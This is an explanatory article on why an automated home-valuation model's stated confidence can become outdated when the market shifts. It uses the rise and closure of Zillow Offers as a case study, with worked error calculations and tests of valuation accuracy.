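# Detecting when a deployed model's confidence is out of date: the case of automated home valuation

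## What a home-valuation model predicts and what its confidence means

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a statistical model that estimates what a home would sell for on a particular date. Mortgage lenders use AVMs to check the value of the property behind a loan, tax offices use them to assess many homes at once, and property websites publish their estimates. iBuyers, companies that make quick cash offers for homes and resell them, use algorithmic prices to set those offers. Zillow Group (2021) announced in November 2021 that it would close its iBuying business, Zillow Offers, and said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than it had expected.

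Many automated valuation models (AVMs) report how far off each estimate is likely to be, based on the model's errors on past sales. If the market changes, those errors no longer indicate how large new ones will be, but the model can keep reporting the same confidence for every new estimate. Any predictor in daily use can have this problem. Housing is convenient for studying it because the prediction can be compared with the actual price once a home sells.

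### What goes in and what comes out

The *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018), a voluntary standard from the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), defines an automated valuation model (AVM) as software that estimates market value from previously collected information about location, market conditions and the property. Each estimate is for a specific date, which may be in the past or the future.

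The Zestimate, which the American property website Zillow publishes for more than 120 million homes, uses typical inputs. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, these include floor area, location, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, tax assessments, earlier sales and seasonal changes in demand. If the home is on the market, they also include the list price and the number of days since listing. The output is a single figure and a range of prices at which the home could reasonably sell.

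AVMs get from inputs to output in two main ways. A comparable-sales model imitates an appraiser. It first searches a database for recent sales of similar homes nearby, often with a numerical measure of dissimilarity, and then adjusts each of those prices for the differences:

value = sale price of the comparable home + adjustments

Suppose a similar house down the road sold for $385,000 without a garage, and a garage is worth $15,000 locally. The adjusted price for a house with a garage is then $400,000. The model repeats this adjustment for several comparable homes and combines the results.

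A hedonic model puts a price on each attribute and adds the prices up. In its simplest form, which IAAO lists among "direct market" models, the equation is

value = B₀ + B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + …

where each X is an attribute, such as floor area, and each B is the amount that one unit of it adds. An analyst estimates the B's from a set of past sales. A multiplicative version raises each attribute to a power and multiplies the results, so that an extra bathroom adds a percentage of the home's value and not a fixed sum.

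The European AVM Alliance's *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022) rank comparable-sales models well above hedonic ones, partly because they use fresh evidence for every valuation. The Alliance is an association of AVM vendors, so its ranking deserves some caution. IAAO treats both kinds as versions of the same sales comparison approach, and notes that a direct market model can support the selection and adjustment of comparable homes. Both kinds can rely on old prices. A hedonic model's coefficients reflect the sales used to estimate them and stay fixed until someone estimates them again. A comparable-sales model uses recent sales directly, but even the newest may be weeks or months old.

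Zillow's model does not fit either description neatly. *Building the Neural Zestimate* explains that the company used to calculate regional price movements, adjust old sale prices by them, train several models on the adjusted prices and combine the estimates. For homes not on the market, it replaced these steps in June 2021 with one national neural network. The network takes the date as an input, split into a long-run trend and a repeating seasonal cycle. This lets it follow a changing market more closely, although it still learns the trend from completed sales.

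### Today's value and the resale price

Zillow describes the Zestimate as an estimate of a home's value today. An iBuyer buys a home, repairs it and resells it some months later, so it has to base its offer on the later sale price instead. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors the business depended on accurately forecasting prices three to six months ahead. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it aimed to become "a market maker, not a market risk taker".

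After Zillow Offers closed, Zillow spokesperson Viet Shelton made the same distinction between the two tasks. He said in CNN Business' *Zillow's home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* that Zillow Offers had used the Zestimate as a "starting point" and that the difficulty was forecasting what the homes would sell for months later. Zillow had an obvious interest in defending its best-known product, but the distinction holds whatever went wrong at Zillow Offers.

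Suppose estimates of a home's current value have a typical error of 5%, and forecasts of the market's movement over the holding period have a typical error of 4 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the resale forecast for one home has a typical error of √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4%. For a single home, that is only modestly more than 5%.

When an iBuyer buys a thousand homes, the valuation errors vary from house to house and largely cancel, provided the model has no general bias and the firm's purchases are a fair sample. The typical error of the average falls from 5% to 5%/√1000, or about 0.16%. But if every home's price moves with the same market, the market error does not shrink, and the firm is still exposed to the full 4 points.

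Zillow refreshes Zestimates several times a week, so an estimate of today's value can catch up with the market, but a refresh cannot change what an iBuyer has already paid. IAAO allows analysts to cautiously extend a price trend a short time beyond the last sales in the data, but warns that the result becomes less reliable as that period lengthens.

### Residuals, intervals and confidence scores

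Checking a model starts with the residual: the sale price minus the predicted price, as a percentage of the predicted price. A home with a predicted price of $400,000 that sells for $424,000 has a residual of +6%. If it sells for $376,000, the residual is −6%. The sign matters, because an iBuyer gains on one of these homes and loses on the other. (The European AVM Alliance subtracts the other way round and divides by the benchmark value, so its figures for the same two homes would be −5.7% and +6.4%.)

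A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true price with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of true prices that fall inside their intervals. 90% intervals are valid if, over many sales, they contain about 90% of the true prices. In the valuation industry, "coverage" often means a model's ability to return a value at all.

Vendors usually report each valuation's uncertainty as a forecast standard deviation (FSD), which measures the spread of percentage error. Douglas Gordon, then director of collateral modeling at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, explained how to read it in *Metrics Matter* (2005). If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of sale prices fall within one FSD of the estimate, 80% within 1.28 and 90% within 1.65. So an FSD of 10% on a $100,000 valuation means roughly a two-in-three chance of a sale between $90,000 and $110,000.

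Gordon also warned that some vendors report a "standard deviation" that describes how well the model fitted its own data, rather than the error to expect in use. Lenders should test which one they have. He would test this by taking sales that are still in progress or too recent to appear in public records, and counting how many prices fall within the stated distance of the model's estimates.

Many users never see an FSD. They see a confidence score, and vendors have built these in different ways:

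- Clear Capital's *Definition of FSD (forecast standard deviation)* describes a score obtained by subtracting the FSD from 100%, so that 7% becomes 93%. HouseCanary's *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores* likewise treats the score and the FSD as one number in two formats.
- Freddie Mac's model, in Gordon's account, used words: "high" for an FSD of 13% or less, "medium" from there to 20%, and "low" above that.
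- Some vendors scored the number of nearby properties or the spread of local values, which Gordon considered unreliable because neither corresponds precisely to the error to expect.

*MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) gives the example of three vendors rating the same property "92", "B" and "High". MISMO, the American mortgage industry's standards organization, has since introduced a common confidence score for automated valuation models (AVMs). Chrisman Commentary (2026), an industry newsletter, defines the score as the probability that the AVM's value is within 10% of the true market value. MISMO gave the standard final status in April 2026 and named six companies that had implemented it (MISMO, 2026).

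The choice of scale greatly affects how safe a valuation looks. The last column below gives the chance of an error under 10% for each FSD, assuming errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| FSD | 100% minus FSD | Freddie Mac label (2005) | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | High | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | High | 68% |
| 13% | 87 | High | 56% |
| 20% | 80 | Medium | 38% |

A valuation with a score of 87 and the label "high" has only slightly better than even odds of being within 10%. The common score removes that confusion. However, according to the Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026), it does not change any vendor's mathematics, data or accuracy, and AVMs remain less reliable in volatile markets and periods of change.

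All of these numbers describe the period the data came from. One common way to produce an FSD is to group past valuations with similar characteristics, compare each with a known price and take the standard deviation of the percentage errors. Applying that FSD to a new valuation assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Zillow's range depends on the same assumption. Its network uses quantile regression, which fits a low and a high price so that chosen shares of past sales fall below each. Zillow says the range reflects the information available at the time.

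A confidence score can still change from week to week. The Appraisal Institute lists limited or older comparable sales, mixed signals and unusual properties among the factors that lower it. A price change that has not yet reached the sales data does not lower the score.

### Two kinds of change, and the wait for an answer

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and price stays the same. IAAO describes such a case, in which a model was trained on few sales like those in a high-end community under development. Buyers may value floor area and location as they did before, but the model now has to estimate prices for large new houses from sales of small old ones. Its errors on the new houses could be much larger than its past errors.

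Under concept drift, the relation between a model's inputs and the price changes, so the same home sells for a different amount. A rise in mortgage rates, for example, can mean that a three-bedroom house that would have sold for $400,000 in spring might sell for $376,000 in autumn, even though its description is the same. Including the date as an input, as Zillow does, helps only to the extent that the learned trend continues. Concept drift, or any other change in the process that sets prices, is a regime change when it is large enough that past errors no longer predict future ones.

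Evidence of drift arrives late because of outcome delay, the time between a prediction and the sale price that shows whether it was right. For an iBuyer, this delay is about as long as the forecast period. If the market turns at the start of June, a home bought that week sells between September and December. Homes bought in March begin to sell in June, but their residuals reflect three months of the old market and only the first days of the new one. Meanwhile, the firm may keep making offers every day at the old level of confidence.

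### A worked example

Take a model whose residuals follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The middle 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% interval is

±1.645 × 5% = ±8.2%

For a home with a predicted price of $400,000, the model's 90% interval is about $367,000 to $433,000. While the market is stable, 5% of homes sell below their intervals and 5% sell above them.

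Now let prices fall 6% without the model following. The average residual moves from zero to −6%, and the interval stays where it was. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The share of sales inside the interval is then

coverage = Φ((8.2 + 6)/5) − Φ((−8.2 + 6)/5)
= Φ(2.84) − Φ(−0.44)
= 0.998 − 0.328
≈ 0.67

Coverage has dropped from 90% to about 67%, but the model's stated coverage is still 90%. By symmetry, a 6% rise in prices gives the same result. This calculation treats the price change as a simple shift. If the errors also scale with prices, coverage is 68% after a fall and 66% after a rise. On the common score, the same home would still show 95%, although the true chance of an error under 10% had dropped to 79%.

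| Price move the model misses | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 2% | 90% | 87% |
| 4% | 90% | 79% |
| 6% | 90% | 67% |
| 8% | 90% | 52% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |

When the model misses a 2% move in prices, coverage drops by only three points, which a firm could easily put down to chance. After the 6% fall, the typical $400,000 home sells for $376,000, still well inside its interval, so most individual sales look unremarkable. But about 33% of homes now sell below their intervals and only 0.2% above. An iBuyer that had budgeted for one home in twenty to sell below its interval would see about one in three do so.

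Recalculating the spread may not reveal the problem either. The residuals after the fall still have a standard deviation of 5% around their new average of −6%, so a vendor that measures spread around the average gets the same FSD as before. The figure rises to 7.8% if the vendor measures spread around zero instead.

The loss of coverage depends on the size of the missed market move relative to the model's normal error. With an FSD of 13%, the top of Freddie Mac's "high" band, the 90% interval would be about ±21%, and the same 6% move would reduce coverage only to 86%. A more accurate model has narrower intervals, so a smaller market move is enough to make its stated confidence wrong.

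## What happened at Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2021

Zillow launched its iBuying business, Zillow Offers, in 2018. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought nearly 9,700 homes, more than in the previous three quarters combined. In early November it announced that it would close the business.

Zillow blamed the failure of Zillow Offers on the difficulty of forecasting home prices. Investors who sued the company alleged that managers had deliberately raised offers above the prices its model and analysts recommended. A backlog of renovations also played some part. Zillow has published its quarterly results but not its individual offers and forecasts, so outsiders can test these explanations only roughly.

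### How Zillow made an offer

To set an offer, Zillow started from the Zestimate, which its pricing analysts adjusted. It then forecast what the home would sell for some months later and allowed for its own costs. The offer could change again if an inspection found that the home needed more work than expected. According to Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to the company.

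Zillow measured its results by unit economics, its term for the average return per home sold as a share of revenue. The return was the resale price minus the cost of buying, renovating, holding and selling the home. The figures in this section exclude interest, as Zillow's target did.

For the second quarter of 2021, for example, Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) reports that buying homes cost 87.1% of resale revenue and that the return was 5.76%, which leaves about 7.1% for other costs. On a home that resold for $400,000, Zillow would have spent $348,400 on the purchase and about $28,600 on other costs, and kept about $23,000.

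Zillow had publicly committed to keeping its unit economics within 200 basis points (2%) of breaking even, which meant a gain or loss of up to $8,000 on a $400,000 home. A return far above that range was also a sign of trouble, because it could mean that Zillow was paying sellers too little or profiting from a price rise it had not forecast. The company hoped to earn 400 to 500 basis points once the business was much larger.

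### From the 2020 pause to the wind-down

In March 2020 Zillow stopped buying homes as the pandemic spread. It kept selling, and by the end of September it owned only 665. Its returns were slightly negative but inside the guardrail, at −89 basis points in the second quarter and about −90 in the third. Purchases returned to their late-2019 level in the last quarter of the year, and by then the market was rising quickly. In its February 2021 letter to shareholders, Zillow (2021) reported that prices had risen more than it expected and that homes bought since the pause were earning more than those bought before it.

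On 25 February 2021, Zillow began presenting the Zestimate as a live initial cash offer for some homes. In May, Zillow (2021) told shareholders that this change was starting to automate its offers. On 15 June, it launched the neural Zestimate, the national neural network described in the previous section. In August, chief executive Rich Barton said that Zillow Offers was back on track towards its goal of buying 5,000 homes a month.

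On 18 October, Zillow confirmed that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to. On 1 November, Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day, Zillow announced that it would wind down Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its workforce.

The table compares each quarter with the guardrail. Zillow did not state its purchases for the last two quarters in these results, but they equal the number of homes it sold plus the change in the number it owned. The third-quarter return comes from the revenue and costs in Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021).

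| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes owned at end | Unit economics (basis points) | Distance outside guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 1,789 | 923 | 1,531 | +668 | 468 above |
| Q1 2021 | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 | +549 | 349 above |
| Q2 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 | about 3,140 | +576 | 376 above |
| Q3 2021 | about 9,680 | 3,032 | 9,790 | about +237 | 37 above |
| Q4 2021, forecast | not given | about 5,000 | not given | −500 to −700 | 300 to 500 below |
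| Q4 2021, actual | about 8,600 | 8,353 | about 10,000 | −619 | 419 below |

Zillow was outside its guardrail in each of these quarters, and in the first four it was earning too much. Barton acknowledged this in August 2021 and said he expected returns to normalize as price growth slowed. When an analyst asked which cost would bring them down, chief financial officer Allen Parker said it would mainly be the cost of buying homes, meaning that Zillow expected to pay more for homes relative to their resale prices.

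The business was also growing quickly. The value of Zillow's unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021. Its borrowing under credit facilities roughly quadrupled over the same nine months, to $2.67 billion.

### The losses, and the accuracy of the last forecast

For the third quarter, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. Zillow said this was because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes it owned, or 7.5% of their cost. Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own.

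In the same quarter, unit economics were still positive. They covered only homes sold during the quarter, which Zillow had held for an average of 74 days. Zillow had therefore bought many of them in the spring, when prices were rising fastest. The homes that caused the write-down were still unsold, so their expected losses were not included.

Zillow's forecast for the fourth quarter was too pessimistic about both sales and prices. Zillow (2022) reported selling 8,353 homes, compared with a forecast of about 5,000. Resale prices were also higher than it had expected, and write-downs came to $93 million, about $160 million less than the midpoint of its forecast.

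The difference is about $18,500 for each of the roughly 8,600 homes bought in the quarter, or a little under 5% of the average resale price. This is only a rough estimate of how much too low the price forecast was, because some of the difference may come from homes Zillow already owned. Faster sales may also have reduced the write-downs, since a home bought and resold at a loss within the quarter isn't included in the end-of-quarter valuation.

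The unit economics forecast was much closer. The actual figure, −619 basis points or a loss of $24,738 per home, was inside the forecast range and slightly worse than its midpoint. Zillow nevertheless described "better unit economics than we projected" in its letter. One possible reason for the mixed result is that Zillow sold about 3,350 more homes than planned, so the average covered a different group of homes.

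In 2021, the Homes segment, which was almost entirely Zillow Offers, lost $881 million before tax. The two write-downs total $397 million, about 45% of that loss. (Zillow's letter gives the total as $405 million, but only the lower figure fits its statement that the write-downs were $160 million smaller than forecast.) The rest of the loss included staff, marketing, technology and interest costs, and $71 million of impairment and restructuring costs.

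### Were prices impossible to forecast?

Barton told investors in November 2021 that Zillow's price forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by much more than it had thought possible. According to Parker, forecasts did not keep up with rising prices in the first half of the year, Zillow decided to buy homes faster, and then price growth slowed sharply.

The market had been unusual. *J. Tucker Testimony* (2021), a statement to a committee of Congress, reported that annual growth in American home values had risen from under 4% in February 2020 to over 13% in May 2021. Homes typically went under contract after 7 days that spring, compared with 22 days in 2019.

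Zillow could lose money even while prices were rising. Suppose it expected prices to rise by 1.5% a month for four months, but they rose by only 0.5% a month. Its homes would resell for about 4% less than forecast. When an analyst on the November call pointed out that most price indices were still rising and asked whether the problem was the market or the forecasts, Barton said it was the forecasts.

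Sales across all iBuyers provide some evidence that the whole market had turned. According to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, the median markup on homes resold by iBuyers fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third, and in several metropolitan areas the typical home resold at a loss. However, these figures include Zillow's own sales, and Zillow bought about 36% of the 27,244 homes that owners sold to iBuyers that quarter.

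According to *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021), Zillow's largest competitor, Opendoor, also expanded greatly in the third quarter, but its net loss per home sold fell. Zillow's rose even without the write-down. This counts against the idea that no iBuyer could have coped with the market. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because net loss per home sold also falls when a company spreads its fixed costs over more sales, and the measure excludes unsold homes.

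Barton said Zillow could solve the forecasting problem "in most markets". But he could not accept how much capital the company would have to risk to become large enough to be consistently profitable, given that similar shocks could happen again. Zillow's forecasting errors therefore explain why it lost money in 2021, but its decision to close Zillow Offers also depended on how much risk it was willing to take.

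### Project Ketchup and the overlays

Investors, former staff and press reports have described a program inside Zillow called Project Ketchup, which aimed to catch up with competing iBuyers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized the investors' account in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024). According to that account, Zillow originally based offers on an algorithm and the judgment of pricing analysts, but under Project Ketchup, purchasing managers systematically added an extra amount, called an overlay, to the recommended price. The investors alleged that the overlays increased purchases and that Zillow then attributed the increase to better pricing models and strong demand.

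Some of Zillow's statements are consistent with this account. Barton said in August 2021 that the company had been testing how sellers responded to price, and that more of them accepted as it "improved our offer strength". Purchases doubled in the second quarter, and in the third they rose to about two and a half times the second-quarter level.

Parker attributed part of the second-quarter increase to the neural Zestimate. But Zillow launched it publicly on 15 June, about two weeks before the quarter ended, so it can explain little of the increase unless the company was already using it to make offers. None of this proves that managers added overlays, since a company can also raise its offers by changing its model or reducing its fees.

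The alleged size of the overlays varies. In the court's summary, managers added as much as 7%, while other versions of the allegation put the average at 4% to 8%. The upper end of that range is doubtful, because the average can't have been 8% if the maximum was 7%.

Even so, overlays of this size would have mattered. Unit economics fell by 1,176 basis points, from +576 in the second quarter to −600 at the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast.

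| Alleged overlay (basis points) | Share of the swing |
|---|---|
| 400 | 34% |
| 700 (the maximum in the court's summary) | 60% |
| 800 | 68% |

The true shares would be slightly smaller, because an overlay is a percentage of the purchase price while unit economics are a percentage of the higher resale price.

These percentages are an upper limit on the overlays' direct effect, and they depend on unproven figures. The effect would be this large only if every home behind the fourth-quarter forecast carried an overlay, no home sold in the second quarter did, and every added dollar was an overpayment. But if Zillow's forecasts were lagging behind the market in the spring, as Parker said, some of the added money could have brought offers closer to what the homes were worth. The calculation also leaves out a possible indirect effect. Sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high,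 and overlays would have produced more of those.

Zillow had also announced that it wanted its returns to fall. Moving from +576 basis points into the guardrail meant a drop of 376 to 776 basis points, which is also about a third to two thirds of the swing. Overlays could have been one way to make that planned reduction. If so, the mistake was to raise offers just as price growth was slowing, so that returns fell below the guardrail's lower limit.

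### The renovation backlog

When Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October 2021, it blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers and supplies. Two weeks later, it gave the same reason for missing its third-quarter revenue forecast. Homes revenue was $1.19 billion, against an expected $1.45 billion. The gap equals about 680 homes at that quarter's average resale price.

The investors alleged that Zillow had caused much of the backlog itself. They said that Project Ketchup reduced both the amount of work Zillow gave contractors and the rates it paid them, and that many contractors responded by doing less for Zillow or refusing new jobs. Zillow's renovation costs did fall, from $13,772 per home sold in the third quarter of 2020 to $7,369 a year later. Lower rates could explain the drop, but so could smaller jobs or homes in better condition. Zillow presented such savings as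 mostly lasting improvements in efficiency.

The direct cost of waiting to sell was small. Holding costs averaged $2,412 per home sold in the third quarter, or about 0.6% of the resale price, so even doubling them would have added only that much again. The larger risk was that each extra month gave prices more time to move away from the forecast. The backlog could have made a pricing error more expensive, but it does not explain why Zillow agreed to pay so much for the homes.

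All three explanations could be partly right. An overlay would raise the price Zillow paid, a slower market would lower the price it received, and a backlog would lengthen the time between purchase and sale. An outsider would need each home's recommended price, overlay, resale forecast and eventual sale price to separate these effects, and Zillow has not published this data.

### The lawsuit and settlement

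Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued. They claimed the company's leaders had misled them about Zillow Offers, and they sought to represent everyone who had lost money on shares bought between 5 August and 2 November. Zillow denied fraud. In the 2024 order on Project Ketchup, the court considered whether the shareholders could sue as a group. It repeated their allegations as background without deciding whether they were true.

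In October 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal. According to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026), the appeal was about the case's status as a class action. The refusal was therefore not a ruling on the allegations.

About three weeks later, on 28 October, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case. Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that the company did not admit wrongdoing, that insurance would cover about $48 million, and that the agreement needed a judge's approval. Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm representing the investors, called it potentially the largest securities settlement in that federal court district's history.

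The issue at trial would have been whether Zillow misled its shareholders, not why it lost money on homes. The parties settled before trial, so no court has decided whether managers added the overlays, how large they were or how much they contributed to the losses.

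## Measuring a valuation model's error

Zillow has not published its home-by-home forecasts, but any company that keeps its predictions can compare each one with the eventual sale price. The model's measured accuracy depends on how the company summarizes the errors, which homes it includes, and what information the model had when it made each prediction.

### Three measures, three months of sales

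Tests of AVMs commonly use these measures:

- Median absolute percentage error. Express each error as a percentage of the sale price, ignore its sign, and take the middle value. Half of the estimates are closer than this and half are further away.
- Share within 10%. Count the estimates that fall within 10% of the sale price.
- Median signed error. Take the middle residual and keep its sign. A negative figure means that the typical home sold for less than the model predicted.

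The first two measures divide by the sale price, while a residual divides by the predicted price. A home with a predicted price of $400,000 that sells for $384,000 therefore has a residual of −4% and an absolute error of 4.2%.

Suppose a model values nine homes at $400,000 each in March, nine more in April and nine more in May. The table lists what they sold for, from lowest to highest.

| | March | April | May |
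|---|---|---|---|
| Sale prices ($ thousands) | 352, 376, 384, 392, 400, 408, 416, 424, 448 | 352, 376, 376, 384, 384, 392, 392, 400, 448 | 256, 376, 384, 392, 400, 408, 416, 424, 448 |
| Median absolute error | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Within 10% of sale price | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Median signed error | 0% | −4% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 5.4% | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Standard deviation of residuals | 7.1% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
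| Total sale prices minus total predictions | $0 | −$96,000 | −$96,000 |

In March, the absolute errors in order of size are 0%, 2.0%, 2.0%, 3.8%, 4.2%, 5.7%, 6.4%, 10.7% and 13.6%, so the median, the fifth of the nine, is 4.2%. Four homes sold above the prediction and four below, and their errors cancel, so the total is exactly right.

In April, seven of the nine homes sold below the prediction. The median absolute error and the share within 10% don't change, because neither depends on the direction of an error. The median signed error shows the overvaluation immediately. The standard deviation falls, so an FSD based on it would suggest slightly more confidence after the drift than before.

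In May, eight homes sold for the same prices as in March, but the ninth sold for $256,000, perhaps because of a cracked foundation missing from public records. That one home adds as much to the total error as all of April's drift. None of the three usual measures detects it, because a median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are, and this home was already outside the 10% band in March. The mean absolute error nearly doubles, though, and counting errors above 20% would also have caught the problem.

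It is easy to invent prices that keep the median absolute error exactly the same when the market falls. In a large sample, a falling market does raise the median absolute error, but slowly at first. The next table uses a model whose residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%. For simplicity, every error is given as a share of the predicted price.

| Fall in prices the model misses | Median signed error | Median absolute error | Within 10% |
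|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 95% |
| 2% | −2% | 3.6% | 94% |
| 4% | −4% | 4.5% | 88% |
| 6% | −6% | 6.1% | 79% |

After a 2% fall in prices, the median absolute error has risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point, although an iBuyer would lose the full 2% on its average home. The error rises so little because homes that would have sold below their predictions now have larger errors, but many that would have sold above them have smaller ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

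### Zillow's published accuracy

In an accuracy table last updated on 8 November 2026, Zillow reports a nationwide median error of 1.80% for homes on the market and 7.21% for homes off the market. For a home that sells for $400,000, those errors are $7,200 and about $28,800. The figures have changed little since March 2022, when they were 1.9% and 6.9%. This is weak evidence that the model hasn't drifted, because both are absolute errors, which ignore whether an estimate was too high or too low.

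For listed homes, Zillow also publishes the share of estimates within 5%, 10% and 20% of the sale price in each large metropolitan area. Areas with similar median errors can differ in how often large errors occur. Boston and St. Louis have almost the same median error, 2.27% and 2.28%, but 1.17% of estimates in St. Louis are off by more than 20%, compared with 0.45% in Boston.

The same data show that real valuation errors do not follow a bell curve closely. Atlanta's median error is 1.52%. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, that median would imply a standard deviation of about 2.25%, and only about one estimate in 100,000 would miss by more than 10%. The actual share is 3.14%, or about one in 32. Calculations that assume a bell curve are useful for showing the effect of a shift in prices, but they can badly understate the number of very large errors.

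### The effect of the asking price

Much of the gap between 1.80% and 7.21% comes from information that becomes available when an owner lists a home. The listing gives a new description of the property, which may correct mistakes in the public record, and an asking price, which the Zestimate now uses as an input. The seller's agent has usually visited the home and looked at recent local sales before suggesting that price. Zillow measures its accuracy on listed homes using the last Zestimate before a home goes under contract, so the estimate can also reflect any price cuts.

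Zillow once criticized a competitor for relying on asking prices. Zillow's *Home Value Estimates* compared the Zestimate with the estimates of Redfin, another property website, for homes in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The homes first went on the market between 23 December 2016 and 23 January 2017. Zillow's analysts recovered Redfin's earlier estimates from Google's cached copies of its pages. Among homes that later sold and had a sale price, they had both companies' estimates from before listing for 359 homes and from after listing for 404.

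| Median absolute error | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Redfin | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| Asking price alone | – | 3.6% |

Redfin's estimates were less accurate than Zillow's before the homes were listed and more accurate afterwards. After listing, the asking price alone predicted the sale price better than the Zestimate did. The ranking of the two companies deserves little weight, because Zillow was evaluating a competitor and used one month of listings from one county. The improvement after listing is more informative because it appeared in both companies' estimates.

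At the time, Zillow used the asking price only to choose between estimates it had already calculated, when the one it would normally have chosen was far from that price. Zillow attributed most of its own improvement to better information about the homes. The gap between error on listed homes and error on unlisted homes therefore reflects more than the effect of the asking price.

Zillow also gave the example of a South Carolina agent who accidentally listed a $129,900 home for $129,900,000. Redfin's estimate rose to more than $130 million, while the Zestimate stayed at around $120,000. The home eventually sold for $130,000.

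An out-of-date model is much harder to notice than a typing error like this when the published estimate relies mostly on a sensible asking price. Suppose prices have fallen 6% and a model still values a house at $400,000. The agent knows the market has weakened and lists the house for $380,000, and it sells for $376,000. If the published estimate gives the asking price 90% of the weight and the model 10%, it comes to $382,000, which is 1.6% above the sale price, while the model's own value is 6.4% above it. As long as agents keep up with the market, the published accuracy for listed homes can stay excellent while the model gets worse.

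An iBuyer generally makes its offer before the home has an asking price, so the error on unlisted homes is the better starting point for judging its valuations, although an inspection may make them more accurate. That figure covers only estimates of current value for homes that later sold. It does not account for the error in forecasting a resale price months ahead or for sellers' tendency to accept offers that are too high.

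### Errors in particular neighbourhoods and price ranges

A national or citywide figure can also hide a group of homes that the model values badly. Suppose nine in ten sales are in areas where the standard deviation of the residuals is 5%, and the rest are in an area where it is 15%. The median absolute error is 3.4% in the first areas and about 10% in the other, but only 3.6% for all the sales together.

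*New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*, a summary from the operations research association INFORMS, describes research which found that the Zestimate tends to be less accurate in lower-income neighbourhoods. The researchers estimated that it still helped sellers there more, raising their profits by 4.78%, compared with 4.21% in wealthier neighbourhoods. They attributed the difference to greater initial uncertainty about what homes in poorer areas were worth. An estimate can be useful to a seller who has little other information and still be too inaccurate for a company that intends to buy the home.

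If an analyst compares errors across price ranges by grouping homes by sale price, even an unbiased model will seem to undervalue expensive homes and overvalue cheap ones. This happens because the top group will include many homes that sold for unusually high amounts, and the bottom group many that sold for unusually low amounts. Grouping homes by predicted price avoids this, because the groups then don't depend on whether a home sold for more or less than expected.

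### Checking the stated uncertainty

A model's errors can be small even when its confidence measures are unreliable, so the European AVM Alliance treats accuracy and the reliability of those measures as separate aspects of performance.

Dividing each residual by the FSD that the vendor reported for that valuation is a way to check the FSDs. A residual of −12% gives a ratio of −2.4, which should be rare, if the FSD is 5%, but only about −0.9 if the FSD is 13%. If the FSDs are right, the ratios should average about zero and have a standard deviation of about 1. A standard deviation of 1.5 would mean the errors were 50% more spread out than the vendor stated. An average well below zero would mean the model was valuing homes too highly.

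The check should be repeated separately for high and low FSDs. Suppose half of a vendor's valuations have an FSD of 5% but a true spread of 6.5%, while the other half have an FSD of 10% but a true spread of 5.6%. Across all the valuations, the ratios have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so the FSDs look right, but the valuations that the vendor marked as safer are less accurate than the rest.

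Passing this test shows only that a vendor's figures are right for groups of homes. *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models* (Matysiak, 2023) considers how a professional valuer could judge a single estimate. European law and valuation standards let valuers use an AVM as one tool among several, but valuers must be able to satisfy themselves and the client that the AVM's report, inputs and outputs are relevant to the property.

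### Rules for a fair test

The tester should save each prediction before the owner lists the home, so that the asking price cannot affect it. Zillow describes pre-listing estimates as the usual basis for AVM tests. In the King County comparison, it accepted a cached Redfin page only if the copy dated from a few days before the listing. An iBuyer should also save its resale forecast on the day it makes an offer and later compare it with the resale price.

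Saving the predictions matters because a website's record of past estimates can change. Zillow shows up to ten years of earlier Zestimates for a home, but it sometimes recalculates them after a major improvement to its data or algorithm. Later sales don't influence the new values, but the engineers who designed the improved algorithm knew how the market had turned out. A recalculated Zestimate for June 2021 is what a newer model would have estimated from the data of that time, and it may differ from the one a homeowner saw that month.

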